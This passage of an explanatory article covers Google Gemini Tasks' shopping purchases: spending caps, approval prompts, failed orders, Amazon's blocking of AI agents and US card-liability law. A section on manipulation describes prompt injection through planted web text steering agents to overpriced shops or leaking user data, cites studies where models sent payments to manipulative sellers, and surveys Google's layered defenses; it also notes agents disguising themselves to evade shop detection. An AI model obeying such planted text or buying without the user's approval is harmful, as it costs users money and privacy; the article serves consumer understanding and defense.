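The available evidence suggests that Tasks works with the user present. VentureBeat reported in May (*Google's new AI agent can draft your emails, monitor your inbox*) that Spark would not buy things autonomously at launch and that users would be able to review each transaction. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that payments in Spark still required human approval. Tasks also pauses for confirmation before it clicks "Buy". This is much closer to approving a final basket than to approving conditions in advance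 and leaving.

The spending cap complicates this, because the user sets it before Gemini has found a product. Google could record the cap as a price limit in an open Payment Mandate, which payment companies could check, or keep it as a setting in its own software, where only Google would enforce it. The two designs would look the same to the user.

Google's longer-term plan is closer to the ticket example. In its May post, Google described an agent that buys only when it finds a match for the brands, products and spending limit the user has named. Version 0.2 has standard conditions for products and merchants but none for brands, so the agent would have to translate a brand into a list of specific products, or Google would have to add a brand condition that shops recognize.

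Merchants may be the main obstacle for now. Both closed mandates depend on an order that the merchant has signed, and ordinary shopping websites don't produce one. The Universal Commerce Protocol lets merchants provide signed orders, but Google hadn't added it to Gemini when payments launched. Gemini therefore probably can't exchange a full set of version 0.2 mandates with most of the merchants it visits through their web pages.

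AP2 allows for this by letting a shop that doesn't support mandates use an ordinary checkout instead. It also lets one company run the agent, show the approval screen and supply the payment token. Google could do all three for a Tasks purchase and keep its own record of what the user approved, while the shop received what looked like any other card order.

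## Setting the spending cap and confirming the order

Google gives Tasks users two main controls over a purchase. They can set a spending cap before Gemini starts shopping, and Google has designed Gemini to ask for approval before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". The approval request lets the user turn down an unsuitable item that is within the cap, such as a charger with the wrong wattage.

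### How firm the cap is

Newsroom America describes a "hard spending cap" that users can set upfront, while Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, calls it a budget. A shopper might accept going $2 over a budget, but Gemini shouldn't be able to exceed a hard cap. Both describe Woodward's post, and neither explains what happens when the best product costs slightly more than the limit. Gemini might drop the product or ask the user to raise the cap.

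The cap appears to be optional, since both write that users "can" set one. Neither mentions a maximum set by Google. The card's credit limit still applies, but it is often thousands of dollars, so it does little to prevent overspending on a small purchase such as a charger.

The cap's reliability also depends on how Google stores the number. For shopping in an ordinary Gemini chat, Google suggests requests such as "Find me a new laptop for college under $800", where the price helps Gemini choose which laptops to show. If the cap in Tasks worked the same way, the language model would have to keep track of the figure and apply it correctly at checkout, perhaps after visiting dozens of pages. A separate setting would be safer, because ordinary software could compare it with the total and block any purchase over the cap. The word "hard" suggests a separate setting. If Gemini offers one, users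 should fill it in even if they have already mentioned a price in their request.

### What a $60 cap counts

Suppose a user sets a cap of $60 and Gemini finds a charger for $49.99, plus $4.00 in sales tax at 8%. One shop charges $5.99 for shipping, for a total of $59.98. Another sells the charger at the same price but charges $7.99 for shipping, for a total of $61.98. Whether Gemini can buy from the second shop depends on whether the cap includes tax and shipping.

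| What the cap counts | First shop | Second shop | Within the $60 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger only | $49.99 | $49.99 | Both |
| Charger and tax | $53.99 | $53.99 | Both |
| Charger and shipping | $55.98 | $57.98 | Both |
| Charger, tax and shipping | $59.98 | $61.98 | First shop only |

Most people who set a $60 cap would expect to pay no more than $60, so the last row is the most natural reading. Newsroom America and Steele don't say whether Google applies the cap that way. If the cap covered only the product, Gemini could choose a $60 charger, and the user would pay $72.79 after 8% tax and $7.99 shipping.

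It is usually better to leave the cap at $60 and check the total before approving the order than to lower the cap to $48. The lower cap would keep the bill under $60 at either shop even if the cap ignored tax and shipping, but it would also rule out the $49.99 charger, including the offer that comes to $59.98.

Gemini often can't calculate the total until it reaches the checkout, because tax and shipping depend on the address. Some US states also tax shipping, which at 8% would add another 48 cents to the first shop's order and bring it to $60.46, just over the cap.

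Discounts cause the opposite problem. Woodward's charger order used a code worth $10. If the second shop accepted a similar code and applied it before tax, its total would fall from $61.98 to $51.18, which is less than the first shop's price. An agent that rejected every basket over $60 before looking for codes would miss the cheaper order.

The "Buy for me" feature avoids most of this uncertainty because Google checks the final price against the full total the shopper confirmed. Google could also apply the cap in Tasks to the full total, but Gemini would then have to go further through each shop's checkout before comparing offers.

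### One order, one task or one month

A cap can cover a single order, everything Gemini buys during a task, or all its purchases over a period. If a user asks for party supplies and Gemini orders from three shops, a $60 cap on each order would allow up to $180 in total, while the same cap on the task would allow only $60.

The difference grows when several tasks run at once. In its October instructions for Spark, Google allowed up to 15 tasks at a time. If that limit still applies and each task has its own $60 cap, Gemini could spend $900 without exceeding any cap.

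The period a cap covers also matters for schedules, which are instructions that Gemini carries out automatically at a set time or after a particular event. A weekly grocery order capped at $60 each time could cost up to $3,120 over a year. A $60 monthly cap would stop most of those orders, which might surprise a user who meant $60 a week.

AP2 has conditions for both a single payment and total spending, but it is unclear from accounts of the launch which kind of cap Google chose. Google's help article *Make purchases & payments with Gemini Apps* is a good place to check for a current rule. Without a clear answer, it is safer to assume that the cap resets with every order.

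Some charges also change after checkout. Supermarkets often weigh fruit and meat when they pack an order, and a driver's tip may be added later. A grocery basket that cost $58 when Gemini checked it could end up costing $62. If Gemini compares the price with the cap only before ordering, it can't prevent the increase.

### Who enforces the limit

Google can enforce the cap in its own software or pass it to companies that check the payment. Google's software could use the basket's contents, so it could apply any of the four rules in the table. A bank normally receives only the amount of the charge. A bank or card network enforcing a $60 limit would therefore have to count tax and shipping, and the $61.98 order would fail.

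Other payment systems show how an outside check could work. With Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa can compare a charge with the user's maximum. Some card companies let customers create a virtual card number with its own spending limit, and the issuer normally declines a charge above it. Either check could stop the $61.98 payment even if Gemini misread the shipping price, a backup that a cap existing only in Google's software doesn't provide.

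An outside check can also miss overspending. If a shop splits a $70 order into two shipments and charges $35 for each, both payments would pass a $60 limit on individual charges. To catch this, the bank or network would have to add the payments together.

The outside check may also not apply if Gemini pays with a different card. According to Rijo, Gemini can sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. Many people have a card saved with shops they use often. If Gemini used that card, it wouldn't need the Google Pay token, so a limit attached to the token wouldn't apply. Google could still apply the cap in its own software, but it hasn't said publicly whether the cap covers cards saved with a shop.

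### When Gemini asks for approval

Steele reports that Gemini requires human approval before it gives out payment or private account information. Newsroom America describes a pause before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". At a shop the user has never visited, the two checks could happen almost together, because Gemini has to provide payment details to place the order. At a shop that already has the user's card, Gemini could buy without giving out any payment details, so only a pause before the click would protect the user.

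Gemini also has to identify which click commits the user to pay. The button might read "Place order", "Subscribe" or "Start free trial". A hotel might take a booking now and charge a penalty if the guest doesn't arrive. According to Google's October instructions for Spark, Google designed Gemini to request confirmation before submitting web forms, sending messages and changing the user's data, as well as before obvious purchases. A request before every form would catch many less obvious purchases, but it would also interrupt harmless steps such as entering a postcode to check delivery.

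Rijo notes that Gemini sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Spark did something similar when a website needed a card number. Users have more control this way than with an approval request because they see the shop's own page and place the order themselves, but it is less convenient, particularly on a phone.

In October, users could take over at any time, even if Gemini hadn't asked them to, by opening the task's work panel and selecting the remote browser. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ended the browsing, but Gemini might then try to continue the task in another browser or with a different tool. To cancel the task completely, the user had to click Stop in the Spark text box. Google has since redesigned the app, so the buttons may have moved, but someone trying to prevent a purchase should make sure they have cancelled the task as well as the browsing.

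Newsroom America reports that users can adjust task settings, but it doesn't say whether those settings can turn off purchase confirmations. The October instructions explained how to turn off web browsing or Spark itself but didn't mention a way to turn off confirmations.

### Why Google does not promise that Gemini will ask

In its May 2026 onboarding text for Spark, Google warned users that the agent might act without asking. By October, Google described Gemini in its instructions as "designed to ask" before making purchases and added that its safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks".

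These statements are compatible, because Google can design an agent to stop before every purchase and still expect it to miss one occasionally. Gemini may fail to identify a button that places an order, or a prompt injection may cause it to skip the pause. The May warning came before Spark could pay with tokens, so it isn't evidence that Tasks now buys things without permission. But Google hasn't replaced the cautious wording with a firm promise. Newsroom America's account of the November launch still describes Gemini as "designed to pause" and quotes Woodward's admission that Google's testing hadn't eliminated every mistake.

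Google has made a firmer promise about a different feature, agentic checkout. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, which introduced the feature in November 2025, says "We'll always ask for your permission first". The shopper picked an item to track and a price, and Google offered to buy the item if its price fell far enough. Google bought it only after the shopper confirmed the purchase and the shipping details.

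The promise to get the shopper's confirmation before buying is easier to keep in agentic checkout, where ordinary software can wait for the shopper to press a particular button before starting the purchase. In Tasks, Gemini may already be working through a shop's website, so the system has to detect when it is about to buy.

The cautious wording is also older than Spark. A November 2025 entry in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describes Gemini Agent, an earlier experimental tool that could also browse the web, as "designed to get your confirmation" before a purchase. Google goes further in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, telling users that they are responsible for "unexpected results like purchases" when Gemini operates the browser.

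An independent spending limit is most useful when Gemini fails to ask for confirmation before a purchase. If it orders a $400 pair of headphones without asking, a limit enforced by the card network or issuer could still stop the payment. A cap in Google's software might also work if Google keeps it separate from the language model. If the same model has to apply the cap and pause for confirmation, one error could defeat both safeguards.

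### When the user is away

People may want an agent to shop while they are asleep or at work, when they can't easily confirm an order. If a scheduled task reaches the checkout at 3 a.m., the design described by Newsroom America implies that Gemini should stop and wait. Newsroom America doesn't explain how long Gemini waits or how it contacts the user.

During a delay, the shop might empty the basket, sell the last charger or end a discount. If the user approves a $59.98 order at 8 a.m. and the price has risen to $64.98, Gemini should check the new total against the cap and ask for approval again. "Buy for me" would cancel such a purchase, but Google hasn't publicly described an equivalent rule for Tasks.

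In October, Google advised users to avoid scheduling sensitive tasks. It warned that if a schedule ran while the user was offline, they might be unable to stop Gemini from "completing an unintended action". Google added that some tasks "may require your confirmation", which doesn't guarantee that every scheduled purchase will wait for it. A user who wants to be sure could schedule Gemini to find the product and report back, then start the purchase themselves.

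Under the October rules, turning Spark off only paused its schedules, and turning it back on resumed them automatically. Someone who stopped using Gemini during a holiday could find an old shopping schedule running again afterwards. It is worth checking the list of schedules before turning Spark back on.

### What to check before approving

A shopper who chose the product already knows most of what is in the order. A Tasks user may be seeing it for the first time when Gemini asks for approval, so a quick look at the price isn't enough. The main things to check are:

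- **The exact product.** For a charger, this includes the wattage, connector, colour and quantity. A listing may sell several versions under one name.
- **The seller.** On a marketplace, the company that sells the charger may differ from the company that runs the website.
- **The final total.** It should include tax, shipping and any tip. A product price of $49.99 doesn't show whether the user will pay $59.98 or $61.98.
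- **The card and address.** Google Pay may fill these in automatically, as it does in a Gemini chat, and the order could go to an old address.
- **Future payments.** A free trial may turn into a subscription. For select purchases in Gemini, Google Pay also lets shoppers choose an instalment plan from an outside provider. Paying $61.98 in four instalments would make the first about $15.50, but the user would still owe the full amount.
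- **Delivery and returns.** A cheap charger may arrive after the trip it was meant for, or the shop may refuse to take it back.

If the request leaves out any of these details, the user can ask Gemini for them or check the shop's page before approving. The shop's page is the better source for an expensive purchase, because Gemini may repeat its own mistake in the summary. For example, if it misread the 20-watt charger as a 65-watt model, it could list "65 watts" there too.

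### Approving each order or approving in advance

A confirmation protects the user only if they read it. In its October instructions, Google told users to review requests closely and called their supervision "the most important way to protect against risk". But Gemini could ask for approval several times during one task. A first order through the user's own Chrome browser might bring separate requests to connect Chrome, start browsing, sign in with Google and make the purchase.

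Security researchers have found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect they call habituation. Someone who has approved three routine requests may tap "yes" on the fourth before noticing the $61.98 price. Unlike the security warnings in most of this research, a purchase request shows a price and a product that the user cares about. That may hold people's attention longer, but probably not forever if nearly every order is correct.

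Approving conditions in advance reduces interruptions and avoids losing scarce tickets while the agent waits for an answer, but the user has to describe everything important beforehand. A $60 cap and a list of approved shops would stop many bad purchases, though not the purchase of the 20-watt charger.

For a first purchase or an unfamiliar product, confirming the final order is worth the interruption because the user can catch mistakes they didn't think to rule out in the request. Advance approval makes more sense for repeat orders, such as the same cat food from the same shop every month. The user already knows the product is suitable, so the main risks are a higher price, a substitute or a duplicate order. Ordinary software can check for all three and interrupt the user only when it finds one.

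Google could make its confirmations more effective by requesting fewer of them for minor steps. Users would have more reason to read a single request showing the full order than one that followed several requests to browse and sign in. The request could also highlight anything unusual, such as a new seller or a total close to the cap.

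## How a purchase fails or goes wrong

If an order fails, the user usually loses only some time, but a wrong order can cost money. The user may not notice the mistake until the parcel arrives or a subscription renews.

### When the order does not go through

According to Google, people may see a "Purchase failed" message after using the "Buy" button in a Gemini chat if the item sells out, the bank declines the card, or the order form requires information that Gemini doesn't have. The message may be worded differently in Tasks, but the same problems can arise at any shop. For example, a shop can sell its last charger while Gemini is still comparing models or waiting for approval.

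If an item has sold out, Gemini can look for another seller. Buying from that seller is effectively a new order, because the price, delivery date and returns policy may all differ. Retrying a declined card won't help if the card has expired, and if the bank suspected fraud, the cardholder may have to contact the bank before a second attempt can succeed.

Many shops also ask customers to sign in before they pay. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes how Gemini handled sign-in before it could pay with tokens. In the user's own copy of Chrome, Gemini could reach every site where the user was already signed in and, with permission, use saved passwords. In a remote browser on Google's computers, the task stopped at a sign-in page until the user took over.

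Gemini could switch between the browser on the user's computer and a remote browser during a task. If the user closed their laptop, the task might continue in the remote browser, where the purchase could stall because the shop might not recognize the user's account. Google saved sign-in data from the remote browser for later sessions but sometimes deleted it automatically, so a shop could ask for the password again. Rijo reported in November that Tasks signs in to websites with stored passwords, which may have removed some of these interruptions.

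A stalled task can look as if it is still running. Google told Spark users to check their tasks regularly in case Gemini needed something from them. The same advice applies when Gemini fills the basket but leaves the user to place the order. Most shops don't hold stock for someone who hasn't paid, so a user who mistakes a full basket for a completed purchase may lose the item.

An error message can appear even after the shop has accepted the order. When people shopping in chat see "Something went wrong", Google advises them to look in "My orders" and then check for an email from the merchant, which may take some time to arrive. If they find neither the order nor an email, the order didn't go through. Someone who tells Gemini to try again before the email arrives could end up ordering the same item twice. Deleting the extra order from "My orders" doesn't cancel it.

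### How shops recognize an agent

A shop may also refuse an order because an AI agent is placing it. Every browser sends a short description of itself when it requests a page, and a shop can block requests whose description names a known agent. An agent can avoid this check by sending an ordinary browser's description, so shops also look for the data-centre address and unusual speed that can make a bank suspicious. Some shops then show a puzzle that is easier for people than for software.

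These signs are unreliable. When Gemini works in the user's own Chrome, it is hard to tell apart from the user because it uses the same computer and internet connection. A person on a busy office network can also look like a bot. The shop may not explain the block. If Gemini reports that a page won't load or a basket keeps emptying, the user can open the site themselves to check whether it works for a person.

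Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives shops a more reliable way to recognize an approved agent, which adds a digital signature to its requests. Visa lists the agent's public key in a directory so shops can check the signature. The signature covers the page's address, the time of the request, an expiry time and a single-use number. The agent also marks the request as browsing or paying, and can include information that helps the shop recognize a returning customer.

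The shop, or a security company working for it, looks up the key and checks the signature. A criminal who copied the signature could do little with it, because it expires quickly and works only for that address. The shop can also reject a number it has already received.

A valid signature identifies the agent but doesn't show whether the agent understood its user. Both sides also have to support the protocol, and it is unclear whether Gemini does. Newsroom America reports that Google is working with major websites and security providers to help the web adapt to AI assistants, but doesn't name a method.

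### Amazon's dispute with Meta and Perplexity

Amazon is the most important shop known to be blocking agents. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out of the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the pop-up shown to people who sent Muse to the store: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to the pop-up, Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions, so a shopper who keeps sending an agent may be breaking their agreement with Amazon.

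Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords or payment methods, because a separate storage system held them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Agents that skip the advertisements on those pages threaten some of Amazon's advertising revenue, which TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts at $68 billion in the previous year, about a tenth of its total revenue.

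TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Tasks users may therefore have to place Amazon orders themselves, or let Gemini compare prices and buy elsewhere.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Four days earlier, Amazon (2025) had sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. The complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

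In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "accessed" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

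The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. On 10 September the court turned Amazon down again and left its ruling in place, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

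Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin says Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. At that point the case was still open, and the courts had not settled whether Amazon's terms can keep out an agent that a customer has chosen to use.

The August ruling may help Google less than it helped Perplexity. Gemini resembles Comet when it works in the user's own Chrome, but in the remote browser one of Google's computers contacts the shop, so a court could reach a different conclusion about who is accessing the shop's site. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents. Amazon blocked Muse ten days after its September defeat, using software that needed no court order.

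### When Gemini buys the wrong thing

Gemini may complete an order but buy the wrong product. For example, a user may need a 65-watt laptop charger, but the listing also offers a cheaper 20-watt version, which is already selected. If Gemini overlooks the menu for changing the version, the order confirmation will show the mistake, but a user who reads only the product's name won't notice until the laptop fails to charge.

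Poor value is harder to spot. Suppose Gemini pays $25 for a charger that another reliable shop sells for $18. The receipt looks normal, the charger works and the price is within the cap. The user would have to repeat the search to learn that they had overpaid. Before approving an expensive purchase, users may want to ask Gemini which other offers it considered and why it rejected them.

A duplicate order can happen when Gemini repeats a step after an error, or when the user starts the same task twice. Two order numbers are a better sign of a duplicate than two lines in a banking app, because some banks briefly show both a temporary hold and the final charge for one purchase. The user should compare the merchant's emails with the receipts in Google Wallet and act before the second order ships.

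An unwanted subscription can go unnoticed longer than other purchase errors. Some shops offer a discount to customers who agree to regular deliveries, and an agent looking for the lowest price may choose that option. A one-month trial that looks like a bargain at $5 but renews at $30 a month would cost $335 over the first year. Even if a $60 cap on each order also applied to renewals, it would allow every one of them.

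*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models choose products in a mock online shop. The models, which included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were asked to pick a product from a page of results. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels.

The models favoured products in the top row but differed in which column they preferred. They were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one the shop endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings helped, as they would with human shoppers, but the size of the effect varied sharply between models. The study also showed that a seller could win more sales by adjusting a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, without improving the product.

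A user who asks Gemini for "a good 65-watt charger" could therefore get a different one if the shop rearranged its page. A later version of the paper found that newer models did better when one product was clearly the best choice. A product's position on the page still influenced their choices, even when they read the results as text rather than viewing the page. This suggests that an exact request is safer than a vague one, because each added requirement leaves less to be decided by the order of the results.

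In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft studied a market of 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, which could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The customers wanted things like a restaurant with particular dishes or a contractor for home repairs. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them ideal matches, but did much worse under more realistic conditions. They also tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. When shopping online, the equivalent mistake would be to choose the first suitable charger without checking another shop.

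Both experiments used models older than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the model Google gives free Tasks users, and neither had a person approve the order. A person approving the order could catch a wrong product but would have more trouble noticing a bias towards the top row or the first offer, because the approval request comes after Gemini has narrowed the choice.

In early December 2026, Tasks had been able to make payments for less than three weeks, which is too short a time to judge how often it makes such mistakes. Google asked users at launch to report problems with a thumbs-down, according to Newsroom America. Users shouldn't expect that feedback to cancel an order, so they still need to contact the merchant quickly.

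### When someone manipulates the agent

The planted text in a prompt injection may be on a malicious website or in a customer review on a respectable one. 9to5Google's *Google explains Gemini in Chrome’s agentic browsing security, protections* reports that Google calls prompt injection the "primary new threat" and mentions unwanted financial transactions as one possible result.

An attacker could profit without the user's card number by steering Gemini towards their own overpriced product, or towards a shop that takes payment and sends nothing. They could also try to get private information. Google warns in its Spark instructions that planted text might lead the agent to send the user's emails to someone else or publish details from their documents. Gemini needs to share some personal information to place an order, so the attacker may only have to make an extra request look like part of the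 checkout.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built with AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by giving it malicious instructions. The instructions could change which products the agent ranked highest and make it reveal sensitive user data. AP2's signed mandates are a weak defense against manipulated rankings because the agent ranks the products before the user approves one.

The researchers attacked an agent they had built, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the same attacks would work against Tasks, which uses a newer model and has more protection. Bansal and colleagues found large differences between models when they let some businesses in their simulated market try to manipulate customers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most but was vulnerable to strong prompt injections. GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulative businesses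 when they used prompt injection.

Google doesn't expect to eliminate the problem. In a post about its office software, Google writes that indirect prompt injection, the kind that reaches an AI through web pages and other outside content, is not something "you 'solve' and move on". It combines several defenses instead, so that an attack has to get past more than one. Newsroom America lists an isolated virtual machine for each account, prompt-injection filters and Google Safe Browsing among the protections for Tasks. The Spark instructions add limits on which websites and actions the agent can use. Each has a different weakness when Gemini is shopping:

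| Defense | What it can help prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machine | Malicious code spreading to another user's tasks | A bad order that Gemini places from inside the machine |
| Prompt-injection filters | Planted instructions that the filter recognizes | An attack with unfamiliar wording |
| Safe Browsing | Visits to known scam or malware sites | A new scam shop, or a planted review on a reputable site |
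| Limits on sites and actions | Visits to websites unrelated to the errand | Manipulation by a shop that Gemini needs to visit |

The virtual machine protects computers better than money, because Gemini needs to reach shops and pay them from inside it. An instruction could cause Gemini to buy a $55 charger instead of a $25 one without escaping the virtual machine or exceeding a $60 cap.

Google has published more detail about its defenses in Chrome, some of which may protect Tasks when it uses the user's own browser. SecurityWeek describes a classifier trained to detect prompt injections, which checks each page while Gemini plans its next step. If the classifier finds an attack, it can block actions based on that page. Chrome also keeps a log of the agent's work.

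A second model in Chrome checks whether each planned action serves the user's goal. It receives information about the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't influence it directly. If a user asks Gemini to buy a charger, this check could stop it from transferring money instead. The check is less likely to stop Gemini from buying an overpriced charger, because the user did ask for a charger.

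Chrome also separates sites the agent may only read from those where it can click and type. For example, Gemini could read a review site without being able to enter the user's address there. But it has to be able to type at the shop where it is buying, which the user may never have heard of. The Spark instructions recommend reviewing Gemini's plan before browsing begins, since Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. A user who spots an unfamiliar shop in the plan can rule it out before Gemini gives it their name and address.

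After a manipulated purchase, the only sign the user sees may be a strange choice of product, because planted text can be invisible to people and the attacker can remove it once the order is complete. Anyone who suspects an attack should stop the task, save the conversation and the list of steps Gemini took, and take a screenshot of the shop's page before deleting the chat or turning off Tasks. Under the Spark rules, turning the agent off also deleted its remote browser data, which might have helped show what happened.

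## Who bears the loss under US law

When a Gemini purchase goes wrong, who bears the loss usually depends on whether Gemini had authority to make it. If it did, the cardholder normally owes the money, even for a bad purchase. Otherwise, federal law limits what the bank can make the cardholder pay, often to $50 or nothing.

Regulation Z sets the federal rules for credit cards and Regulation E sets them for debit cards. Their official commentary describes family members and co-workers who misuse a card, and lawyers disagree about how well those examples fit software.

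### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Authority is a concept from agency law, the mostly state-level law about one person acting for another. Actual authority is permission the user gave. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for a particular show with a $400 price limit. Implied authority covers what the user left unsaid but reasonably meant, such as permission to pay the normal booking fee.

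Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe. Suppose a woman often sends her assistant to a shop with her card, and one day she privately tells him to spend no more than $50. If he spends $180, she may still have to pay, because her earlier conduct gave the shop good reason to think he could buy things for her.

A spending cap in Gemini limits Gemini's actual authority. A shop that can't see the cap could argue that a valid token and the user's name and address gave Gemini apparent authority. That argument is weaker if the shop or the bank received the cap with the order, because neither can reasonably rely on permission it knows the user withheld. The argument is also harder to make if the shop thought the user was placing the order personally, because the shop then had no belief about an agent's authority.

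As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A court could treat Google as the agent, acting through Gemini, or treat Gemini as the user's tool, which would make each purchase the user's own act. The Ninth Circuit took the second view of Perplexity's Comet in August 2026, but that case was about hacking law, not payments.

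### Contracts made by software

A shop also needs a valid contract of sale, and two laws make it hard to get out of a contract merely because software placed the order. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, and Congress passed its federal counterpart, E-SIGN, in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which includes much simpler software than Gemini, such as a shop's automatic checkout.

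Under section 14 of UETA, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no person knew of the agents' actions. E-SIGN provides that a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It leaves attribution to other law. The *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, suggests looking to Regulations E and Z, among other places, where attribution again depends on authority.

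Section 10 of UETA lets people cancel some mistaken orders. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to review or correct the order. The shopper can cancel if they promptly tell the shop, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and haven't used or benefited from them.

That rule was written for people who make an error while dealing with someone else's software. In a Tasks purchase, the buyer's own software may have made the error. The user could argue that they made a mistake in dealing with Google's software, such as giving a vague instruction, but the contract they want to cancel is with the shop. If Gemini showed them the order and asked for approval, they also had a chance to correct the mistake.

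Section 10 leaves errors outside this rule to the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom lets a buyer cancel over an error that the seller neither caused nor had reason to notice. So if a shop ships the 20-watt charger Gemini ordered, the shop can probably enforce the sale.

### Credit cards: Regulation Z

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for both regulations, publishes them with official commentary. Under its *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a credit card charge is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A user who keeps the goods will therefore struggle to argue that the charge was unauthorized.

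A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or the value taken before they notified the issuer if that is less. They owe nothing if someone without authority ordered online using only the card number and other details printed on the card. According to the commentary, this is because the issuer then has no way to identify the user. With a payment token, an issuer might argue that a cryptogram or fingerprint check did identify the user, but even then the limit would be $50.

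The issuer must investigate before it can hold the cardholder liable. The commentary suggests comparing the charge with the person's past purchases and checking where the goods went. These checks can expose a thief who ships goods to an unfamiliar address, but they are less helpful when Gemini misreads an instruction, because it will probably send the wrong item to the user's home.

The commentary also provides that if a cardholder gives someone a card and permission to use it, the cardholder is liable for any transaction that exceeds the permission, unless they had already told the issuer that the person could no longer use the card.

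Cardholders can also dispute a charge as a billing error under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. Unauthorized charges qualify, and so do charges for goods that the consumer didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. Under the commentary, this last category includes delivery of the wrong product or quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. Complaints about the quality of accepted goods don't qualify.

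The cardholder's written notice must reach the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement that shows the error. For a statement sent on 15 December 2026, the last day is 13 February 2027. A phone call or a message to Gemini doesn't count, but an online form does if the issuer accepts notices that way. The issuer has 30 days to acknowledge the notice and two full billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as delinquent.

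A cardholder who misses the 60-day deadline loses the billing-error claim for a wrong or missing item, but the separate $50 limit on unauthorized use still applies.

A third option is to raise a claim against the merchant with the issuer under section 1026.12(c). This can cover defective goods, which the billing-error rule often doesn't. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle the problem with the merchant. The purchase must normally exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The distance rule is hard to apply to online purchases because where they took place depends on state law.

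The cardholder can withhold only what they still owe for the purchase. Someone who has already paid the full $180 has nothing to withhold, although they may still have time to report a billing error. The section also gives the cardholder no stronger claim against the card issuer than they have against the merchant. If Gemini chose the wrong headphones and the shop sent what Gemini ordered, the cardholder may have no claim.

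### Debit cards: Regulation E

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit, according to the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*. The definition doesn't mention apparent authority. That omission seems to help a user whose agent ignored a spending cap.

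An exception removes much of that protection. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer furnished the "access device" (a card, code or other means of access to the account) to the person who made it, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets someone make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer notifies the bank.

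Removing a card from Google Pay or turning off Tasks should prevent new purchases, but neither step gives the bank clear notice that Gemini's permission has ended. A user who thinks Gemini may keep spending should contact the bank as well.

A consumer's maximum liability for an unauthorized transfer depends mainly on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* contains the rules, and Benton (2025) explains when each applies in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

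| Situation | When the consumer tells the bank | Most the consumer can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen access device | Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Lost or stolen access device | After two business days, but within 60 days of the statement | $500 |
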